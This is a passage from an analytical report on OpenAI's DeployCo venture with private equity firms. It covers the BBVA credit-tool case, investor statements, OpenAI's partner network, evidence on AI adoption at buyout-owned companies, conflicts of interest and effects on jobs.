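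A simple example shows how this could produce such a large gain. Suppose the first agent gets 60 of 100 cases right. If the reviewing agents catch half of the 40 errors and the first agent corrects them, accuracy rises to 80%. But reviewers make mistakes too. If they also led the first agent to change six of its correct answers to wrong ones, accuracy would reach only 74%.

Reviewing agents help most when they make different mistakes from the agents they check. If both use the same model and that model gets a certain kind of loan contract wrong, the reviewer may approve the error. Each review also uses more computing, which raises the customer's cost per case and OpenAI's revenue. The reviewers were only one part of the new design at BBVA, so they may not account for the whole improvement.

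The accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing what BBVA counted as correct. A correct answer could be an assessment that matched a human analyst's, a report with no wrong figures, or a correct prediction of whether a borrower would repay.

Accuracy can be a very misleading measure of predictions. If 95 of every 100 borrowers repay their loans, a tool that approves everyone is 95% accurate but useless. A score of 80% would look poor on such a test, so BBVA was more likely measuring the quality of the analysis. Even then, a single percentage counts all errors equally, although overlooking a large debt could cost the bank the whole loan and getting the borrower's address wrong might cost nothing.

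If a tool is wrong in one case out of five, someone also has to check its results. Suppose an analyst takes 60 minutes to assess a borrower without the tool. With the tool, the analyst spends 20 minutes checking each result and, if the result is wrong, another 60 minutes redoing the assessment. The table shows the average time per case, assuming the analyst notices every error.

| Accuracy of the tool | Checking | Redoing wrong cases | Total | Time saved |
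|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No tool | None | None | 60 minutes | None |
| 60% | 20 minutes | 24 minutes | 44 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 80% | 20 minutes | 12 minutes | 32 minutes | 28 minutes |

On these assumptions, the improvement would raise the time saved by three quarters. But if the analyst needed 50 minutes to check each case, the tool would waste time even at 80% accuracy. The time BBVA actually saved and the effect on its loan losses are not public. It is also unclear whether the bank's staff use the tool for real lending decisions.

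BBVA has a reason to speak well of OpenAI, since it owns part of DeployCo. But López's account is more believable because it is not especially flattering to the bank, whose own team had worked on the tool for months with less success. The account also supports OpenAI's main argument for forward-deployed engineers, since BBVA was already building with AI but seems not to have known how to design the system.

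It is unclear from this one case whether the bank's team would have found the same solution with more time, or whether a consultancy could have supplied it. The case is also only indirect evidence about DeployCo, because the engineer came from OpenAI's in-house programme. DeployCo should be able to do similar work, with Fournier in charge of its technology and some of the same engineers on loan. But the BBVA case doesn't show whether DeployCo can do it at a hundred companies at once, with hundreds of people who have just joined from other firms.

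### What investors have said since

TPG has given the fullest account of any investor. On TPG's August call with analysts, Winkelried said that the combination of OpenAI's talent and TPG's experience was "already unlocking value in our portfolio" and creating new opportunities to invest. TPG gave no figures for DeployCo's customers, revenue or profit. Winkelried also said the project at Conservice was "resulting in greater growth and efficiency", but DeployCo had only just begun work there, so this was probably an expectation.

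An analyst asked whether DeployCo could help TPG win deals against other buyers. Todd Sisitsky, TPG's president, thought the investment created "a competitive edge". Winkelried added that engineers were only half of what a company needed. It also needed someone to understand its business processes, work with its managers and carry out the change, which he said TPG had done for many years. His argument is plausible, and it is also convenient for TPG because it gives the firm a part in any success DeployCo has.

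TPG's most concrete figure about AI came from Boomi, which sells software for connecting other programs and had built its own AI tool. The tool creates these connections from a description in plain English, and TPG said more than 60% of Boomi's new customers were adopting it. Boomi was earning over $100 million a year in what TPG called "AI-activated" recurring revenue, which TPG expected to double by the end of the year. The label is vague, and some of this revenue may have come from customers who would have bought Boomi's software anyway. Still, Boomi's success supports Thoma Bravo's doubts about whether software companies needed such a venture.

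Bain Capital has said less about results. In September, Max de Groen, a Bain Capital executive, told PE Hub that AI had put "an increased focus on quality" in technology investments (Canton, 2026, *Bain's Max de Groen*). He was talking about which companies are worth buying, so his comment does not show whether DeployCo has improved any that Bain Capital already owns.

In August, TPG did not report a rise in the value of its DeployCo stake. Its private equity portfolios gained about 6% overall in the second quarter. TPG attributed the gain in its main buyout business about equally to higher earnings, higher valuation multiples, and cash flow that paid down debt.

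A reported gain on the stake would be difficult to interpret because OpenAI has guaranteed a return of 17.5% a year. At that rate, a $500 million investment grows to $587.5 million after one year, whether or not DeployCo has found any customers. An investor could reasonably raise the value of its stake by about 4% a quarter just because it expected OpenAI to honor the guarantee. Only a considerably larger increase would suggest that the investor thought DeployCo was doing well.

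OpenAI's own revenue is no better guide to DeployCo's performance. It rose nearly 50% from the previous quarter to $10 billion in the third quarter, according to an unnamed person cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The newspaper linked OpenAI's recovery to new models, lower prices and AI agents. If DeployCo had 400 engineers who each brought in $500,000 a year, its revenue would be $50 million a quarter, or 0.5% of OpenAI's total. At that size, DeployCo could double or fail completely without noticeably changing OpenAI's revenue.

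DeployCo may add more to OpenAI's revenue indirectly, through customers who use OpenAI's models more once the engineers have installed them. That revenue would take time to build, and DeployCo was still choosing its first customers when the third quarter began.

### OpenAI's other ways to reach companies

While building DeployCo, OpenAI also paid other firms to do similar work through its $150 million partner network. Zhao reports that Colleen Kapase, OpenAI's vice president for partnerships, argued that companies need trusted partners to get business value from AI models.

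Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, gave a less flattering reason for the network. He said AI companies had the technical ability but lacked direct access to boards and senior executives, and could not discuss in depth how to transform a business. OpenAI replied that it regularly talked to boards about AI strategy. Vikas Taneja of Boston Consulting Group, which benefits from this division of labour, said consultancies were best at the wider problems of changing an organisation.

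The criticism seems less serious for companies that DeployCo's investors own, because a buyout firm already sits on the board and can introduce DeployCo to the chief executive. At other companies, DeployCo has to gain access as any other supplier would, or rely on a consultancy that already has it. This may be another reason for DeployCo to start with OpenAI's long-standing customers.

IBM joined the partner network in August. According to Greiner (2026), *IBM consultants will deploy OpenAI services*, IBM will set up a dedicated OpenAI practice and have thousands of consultants and engineers certified through the network. It will also add OpenAI's models, ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex to the platform its consultants use. The two companies plan products for banks, governments, telecommunications companies and retailers. They will also expand their existing cybersecurity work and help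 customers modernise old software.

If IBM trains as many people as it plans, it alone will have far more staff able to install OpenAI's products than DeployCo had in the summer. But a certificate does not make a consultant as capable as an engineer who has spent years building such systems. IBM's staff may handle fairly standard projects while DeployCo takes on the harder ones and develops methods that others can copy.

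Mark Tauschek, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Greiner that such alliances were "becoming table stakes", meaning that every serious competitor now needed them, and that this one was "certainly not differentiating". He said customers would choose an AI company first and then a consultancy that worked with it. He thought Microsoft had started with an advantage because it could quickly supply thousands of skilled forward-deployed engineers.

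If Tauschek is right about how customers choose, neither IBM nor DeployCo will win many companies over from Anthropic or Microsoft. They would mainly help companies that had already chosen OpenAI get more from its models. That could still be profitable, but it would do less to strengthen OpenAI against its rivals.

The partner network is also much cheaper than DeployCo. If the reported guarantee covers all $4 billion, the DeployCo investors' claim grows by $700 million in the first year, more than four times the network's $150 million. But OpenAI has control over DeployCo that it lacks over consultancies such as IBM and Accenture, and DeployCo's engineers can tell OpenAI's researchers directly what is going wrong.

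A large bank that wants help with OpenAI's models can now turn to DeployCo, OpenAI's in-house engineers, IBM or one of several consultancies. These groups may compete for the same contract. OpenAI also changed its head of sales while setting up these arrangements. Denise Dresser, who in February had explained why OpenAI chose consultancies as partners, left after less than a year as chief revenue officer. Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI's new revenue chief has a simple mission*, reports that Dresser said she was stepping away, while Fortune's sources suggested that the decision was OpenAI's. The new revenue chief is Dali Rajic, formerly president of the security company Wiz, who has a reputation for disciplined selling to large companies.

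## Whether private equity owners can speed up AI adoption

OpenAI's plan for DeployCo assumes that companies need help installing AI more than they need better models, that private equity owners can get their companies to use AI, and that customers will stay with OpenAI afterwards. No published study has measured DeployCo's effect, so the best evidence comes from research on AI in other companies and on earlier buyouts.

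### Is deployment the main obstacle?

In April Denise Dresser, then OpenAI's chief revenue officer, told sales staff that the biggest "bottleneck" was not the technology but "whether companies can deploy it", according to the Financial Times. The best-known evidence for this view came in 2025 from NANDA, a research project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its researchers conducted 150 interviews with business leaders, surveyed 350 employees and analysed 300 public AI projects, Fortune (2025) reported. They found that only about 5% of the projects were earning a clear return. RCR Wireless' *Seven takeaways from the Gen AI Divide report everybody's talking about* quotes their conclusion that the divide between these projects and the rest came from companies' approach, not the quality of the models.

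The 5% figure is shaky. BigDATAwire notes that the researchers barely explained how they calculated it, and that they counted a trial as a failure if it brought no sustained gain in profit, even if it had some benefit. Critics also questioned the project's ties to companies with their own AI products. It is also unclear what the figure measures, since Fortune applies it to trials and RCR Wireless to organisations. If every company ran ten trials and one succeeded, the success rate would be 10% by trial and 100% by organisation.

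Another NANDA finding is more relevant to DeployCo. Projects with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with 33% for those that companies built alone. But companies may hire partners for the projects they care about most, and a deployed system may never pay for itself.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues) surveyed a much larger sample of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity over the past three years. BCG (2025), which sells advice on adopting AI, similarly found that about 60% of 1,250 companies had got no measurable value from it.

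The executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, which would help a buyout fund only a little. Suppose a company earns $10 million a year and has a payroll of $40 million. Doing the same work with 1.4% less labour would save $560,000 a year and raise earnings by 5.6%. Bain & Company estimates that a typical buyout needs earnings to grow by 10% to 12% every year, so DeployCo would have to do far better than executives expect of AI in general.

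These surveys cannot settle Dresser's claim, because weak models and poor installation would both lead executives to report no effect. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses more detailed data from the records of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations. Three of the paper's five authors work for OpenAI, and the other two were paid contractors. It found that among listed US companies, the median adopter had revenue of about $2.3 billion, compared with $210 million for companies without the product. Adopters had also spent more per employee on sales, administration and management in earlier years, which economists use as a rough measure of how well a company can organise new work.

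That supports Dresser, since every company could buy the same models. But the link with past spending was weaker, and no longer statistically significant, when the authors left out technology and research-heavy sectors. Many of Brookfield's industrial and service businesses are outside those sectors. The study also covers only listed companies, and the authors warn that the pattern may differ among midsized private ones.

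The same records contain some evidence against Dresser's view. The amount of text that ChatGPT Enterprise produced grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, before DeployCo existed. Among companies that had joined by June 2025, it grew about fourfold. Use accelerated in early 2026 in every group of customers, regardless of when they joined. If learning to deploy AI were the main constraint, companies that started at different times should have sped up at different times. The simultaneous jump suggests a common cause, such as better models or new features.

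Deployment is clearly an obstacle, as BBVA's trouble with its credit tool also suggests, but there is no good evidence that it matters more than the quality of the models. The two are hard to separate because a better model may need less help to install. This is a long-term risk for DeployCo, because companies will need fewer engineers if future agents can connect themselves to a customer's systems and test their own work.

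### How far owners can push a technology

Companies owned by private equity seem to be well run. In *Do Private Equity Owned Firms Have Better Management Practices?*, Bloom, Sadun and van Reenen (2015) scored management at more than 15,000 firms. Those with private equity owners did better than family, government and other privately owned firms, and about as well as listed ones. They were especially good at monitoring and continually improving their work. This should help with AI, because a company that already measures how long it takes to process a bill can tell whether an AI agent has made the job faster. But the comparison does not show whether private equity firms improve companies or buy ones that are already well managed.

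*Private equity and workers' career paths* (Agrawal and Tambe, 2016) studied hiring for an earlier technology, using résumés from a US job site to track companies in 4,193 buyouts, about 35% of the US total for the period. After a buyout, companies hired roughly 3% to 7% more information technology (IT) workers a year than companies that private equity had not bought. The effect was close to zero for buyouts in the late 1990s and reached about 10% for some later ones, when new IT systems were spreading quickly.

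Buyout firms therefore seem to have only modestly sped up a change that was already under way. Even this may overstate their influence, since they could have picked companies that were about to invest in IT anyway.

In *Owning With Style*, Pak (2026) used the careers of nearly 9 million employees at 12,775 US companies to study how owners bring about such changes. After a first private equity investment, companies hired more people who had worked at the new owner's earlier companies, mostly for jobs in management, finance and operations. Companies that hired these people then became more like the owner's other companies in the kind of work they did. To check whether the owner was the cause, Pak also compared these companies with others whose deals with the same owner had fallen through.

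Pak's preliminary results suggest that owners spread change through people they already trust. DeployCo's engineers are outsiders and not managers, so a project probably also needs someone inside the company whom the owner trusts and who can change how the staff work.

Data on portfolio companies show that private equity owners have some influence on AI adoption, but that it is limited. *Private equity-backed firms trail venture rivals on AI* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 58.8% of companies backed by private equity had paid AI subscriptions, compared with 77.4% of those backed by venture capital and 40.8% of other businesses. Among manufacturers with private equity owners, the share rose from 27% to 52% in a year.

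These figures come from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, and cover only its customers. They may partly reflect company size. *Corporate AI adoption may be leveling off, according to Ramp data* (2025) reports that 49% of the large businesses in Ramp's data used AI in May 2025, compared with 37% of the small ones. A subscription is also weak evidence that a company has changed the way it works.

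Accordion (2025), a consultancy for private equity, surveyed 200 private equity investors and 200 finance chiefs at companies with such owners. About 98% of the investors had told their finance chiefs to make AI a priority. Lagonsin reports that fewer than one in three finance chiefs had put it to meaningful use, and that nearly 68% did not know where to begin or how to proceed. Accordion sells help with this problem, and its survey is more than a year old. Still, it is the best evidence that DeployCo could be useful to buyout firms, because their orders alone had achieved little.

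More recent surveys are more positive. Consero's *AI Deployment in Finance Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2026) reports that 42% of 102 finance leaders at investor-backed companies had AI broadly or fully built into their work, up from 22% a year earlier. The Consulting Report says that in a survey of more than 550 private equity leaders by the consultancy FTI, 66% saw tangible benefits from AI within 12 months, up from 34%. The respondents were judging their own work, and both surveys come from companies that sell services to the industry. "Tangible benefits" is also a much weaker standard than an effect on productivity, which nine in ten of the executives in Yotzov's survey had not seen.

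*Beyond productivity*, by McKinsey, which owns part of DeployCo, makes the strongest claim about value. Among companies backed by private equity, the median ratio of value to revenue was about 130% higher for those that broadly embraced AI than for those that used it opportunistically. Differences between industries could explain much of the gap. Software companies usually sell for more per dollar of revenue than retailers do, and are also more likely to use AI. In Ramp's data, 76% of technology, media and telecommunications companies with private equity owners paid for AI, compared with 39% in retail and consumer goods.

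Owners may also sell before AI raises profits. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), a study based on annual reports, estimates that 11% of these large listed companies had built AI deeply into their processes by 2025. It found no difference in productivity even among the companies that had adopted AI most deeply. Profitability followed a J-curve, falling early in adoption and rising later. A fund that has just bought a company can wait for profits to recover, but one that has held a company for seven years will not want them to fall just before it sells.

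Results may vary a lot between owners. *The (Heterogeneous) Economic Effects of Private Equity Buyouts* (Davis, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2025) compared about 3,600 US companies bought between 1980 and 2011 with similar companies that private equity never bought. On average, productivity rose strongly in the two years after a buyout, but the effects differed between private equity firms, and those differences persisted. So even if DeployCo does well at TPG's companies, it may not do as well at Advent's.

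DeployCo's investors could measure its effect fairly easily, because DeployCo has too few engineers to serve every company at once. An owner with 40 suitable companies could choose 20 at random to go first and compare their earnings with those of the 20 still waiting. If the owner instead sends the engineers to its best-run companies first, any later comparison will overstate DeployCo's effect.

### Whether customers will stay

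A customised model is hard to replace, as Matt Kropp of Boston Consulting Group told Reuters in March. Most of the difficulty comes from the work of setting it up and learning to use it. Engineers write instructions to suit the model's behaviour, connect it to databases, set its permissions and test it on many real cases. Staff learn which of its answers they need to check. Switching to a rival's model means redoing some of this work.

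Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on OpenAI's models and a rival offers equally good ones for 20% less. If switching costs $600,000, the company needs three years to recover the money, and OpenAI may have cut its own prices by then. If the company's engineers made the models easy to swap when they designed the system, switching might cost $50,000, which the company would recover in three months.

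OpenAI wants to make it hard for customers to switch to a rival. In the April memo, Dresser wrote that OpenAI would be "harder to replace" if customers used several of its products, according to The Decoder. But OpenAI also needs to sell through the cloud platforms its customers already use. For many companies, that platform is Amazon's Bedrock, which offers all the major AI models. Dresser called demand through OpenAI's new partnership with Amazon "frankly staggering", according to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026). A customer that uses OpenAI's models on Bedrock can try a rival's without finding a new cloud supplier.

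A customer's ability to switch suppliers depends as much on its contract as on the technology. A customer that owns its code and test cases can hire another firm to replace the model, as most of Ode's customers could. If DeployCo keeps some of the rights or takes a share of revenue, as OpenAI planned in March, a customer that wants to leave may have to negotiate or start again. DeployCo's contracts are not public.

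Portfolio companies also change owners every few years. About 22% of the buyouts that Davis and colleagues studied were sales from one private equity firm to another. If TPG sold a DeployCo customer to Blackstone, which has a stake in Ode, Blackstone might prefer Ode's engineers.

The fourfold growth in use among early ChatGPT Enterprise customers is a good sign for OpenAI, though total use can rise even if some customers leave. The growth is also weak evidence about custom-built systems, which are too new to have a record of renewals.

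### An owner on both sides of the contract

The Financial Times reported in April that DeployCo's clients would mainly be its investors' portfolio companies. A private equity firm could therefore own part of the supplier while controlling the customer's board. The Private Equity Stakeholder Project, a group critical of the industry, argues in *AI partnerships at PE firms could put millions of jobs at risk* (2026) that such deals encourage companies to adopt the tools their owners have invested in.

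Private equity owners have little direct financial motive to have their companies overpay for these systems. Suppose DeployCo charges a portfolio company $1.5 million for a system that a rival would build equally well for $1 million. If a Brookfield fund owns 80% of the company, it bears $400,000 of the extra $500,000. Brookfield owns about 3.6% of DeployCo, so it would gain at most $18,000 from the overcharge, and probably nothing as long as it receives only the guaranteed minimum. Blackstone, which owns a fifth of Ode, would still gain only $100,000 from a similar overcharge.

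But the gain and the loss may fall on different people. A private equity firm runs several funds with different clients, and the fund that holds the DeployCo stake may not be the one that owns the customer. Any managers who own shares in the customer would lose too. The loss would be much larger than $500,000 if the customer ended up with a worse system and earned less every year.

Private equity firms also have less direct motives. They may want to stay on good terms with OpenAI to get early access to its models or a chance to invest in it again. They also need to show their own clients that joining DeployCo was a good idea, and they can use a portfolio company that works with it as an example. The guaranteed return doesn't weaken these motives.

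TPG and Brookfield have said that their companies can use other suppliers. That is an important protection, but a manager may hesitate to reject the owner's choice when the owner approves the budget and can replace the management. It would be a stronger safeguard if the company invited at least one competing bid and let directors with no tie to the owner choose the supplier. The owner could also disclose its stake in DeployCo to the other shareholders and the fund's clients. Many funds have a committee of clients that reviews such conflicts, although it is unlikely to examine every software contract.

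Contract terms can limit the harm of a bad choice. A company could pay part of the fee only when the system works as promised, keep ownership of its code, and insist on the right to switch models. The last two would also make the company easier to sell, so a private equity firm has good reason to ask for them even though they make it easier for the customer to leave OpenAI.

### Jobs after a buyout

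The Private Equity Stakeholder Project also fears that private equity firms will use AI to cut jobs quickly. It lists 71 large companies, with almost 2 million employees in total, whose owners are pushing to introduce AI. It also cites a 2019 study of buyouts. According to Axios' *Private equity takeovers result in significant job losses* (2019), the study found that employment fell by an average of 4.4% over the two years after a buyout, relative to similar companies.

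The average conceals a large difference between types of buyout, according to the version of that research that Davis and colleagues published in 2025. Two years after a buyout, employment had fallen by 12% at companies that private equity took off the stock market but had risen by 15% at companies that were already private, again relative to similar companies. The researchers had expected this difference because buyers have more waste to cut at listed companies, while private ones often lack money to grow. Many of the midsized companies that DeployCo hopes to serve were probably private before their buyouts, so the 15% increase may be the better guide for them.

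A company can add jobs overall while many of its existing staff lose theirs. *Buyouts with Payouts* (Isen, Richmond and colleagues, 2025) used US tax records to follow individual workers. Employment and earnings fell among existing staff after a buyout but recovered within a decade, though older workers, better-paid workers and managers suffered large and lasting losses. In Germany, Antoni, Maug and Obernberger (2018) studied more than 152,000 employees of bought-out companies and found lower employment, higher staff turnover and lower earnings.

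Economists also disagree about what the productivity gains mean. *Private Equity and Workers* (2025), by Josh Lerner and co-authors, found that private equity managers shrank plants that were less productive and moved high-wage workers to better ones. Lerner and his co-authors see this as efficient. A reply from the Center for Economic and Policy Research, also titled *Private Equity and Workers*, compares it to raising the average height in a bar by asking the short customers to leave. AI could raise productivity by letting the same people produce more, but an owner could also use it to produce the same amount with fewer people.

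The best reason for optimism is Agrawal and Tambe's finding that workers at companies that went through a buyout later spent 6 to 9 percentage points more of their time employed than similar workers elsewhere. The gains were largest in jobs that computers had changed, apparently because people learned skills that other employers wanted. Learning them took 1.3 years on average. The sample left out people who did not look for work online. AI may also not have the same effect, because the earlier systems needed people to run them, whereas an AI agent may take over the whole task.

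Early evidence on how AI affects jobs is mixed. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) tracked nearly 62 million workers at 285,000 US firms. From early 2023, junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted generative AI, relative to firms that did not, mainly because adopters hired fewer people. Hosseini and Lichtinger identified adopters by their advertisements for staff to install AI, so they would miss a company that used DeployCo's engineers instead. Chatterji and colleagues found that early-career workers were also the heaviest users of ChatGPT Enterprise, so it may be hard to tell at first whether AI is helping or replacing them.

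*AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (2026), a note from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, found that AI has had no significant overall effect on job advertisements so far, though it may be hurting some occupations while firms recruit for others. The executives in Yotzov's survey expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7% over three years, which would be about 14,000 jobs at the 71 companies on the campaigners' list. Companies under pressure to raise profits before a sale could cut more. But Consero found that 87% of the finance leaders it surveyed were hiring more finance staff.

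Critics also point to individual companies. Private Equity Stakeholder Project's *Private equity's AI strategy* (2026) describes how the German publisher Axel Springer, then partly owned by the buyout firm KKR, told staff in 2023 that it would part with people whose tasks AI or other automated systems could do. Its workforce has fallen from 17,000 in 2021 to 10,000, but part of that drop came from the group splitting in two in 2025, not from job losses.

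The group's other example, the audience-measurement company Nielsen, has a closer link to DeployCo because Brookfield is one of Nielsen's owners. Nielsen's workforce fell from about 15,000 before its 2022 buyout to about 13,000. The company announced its main round of cuts, about 9% of staff, in 2023, three years before DeployCo existed. One news outlet linked the layoffs to debt from the buyout.
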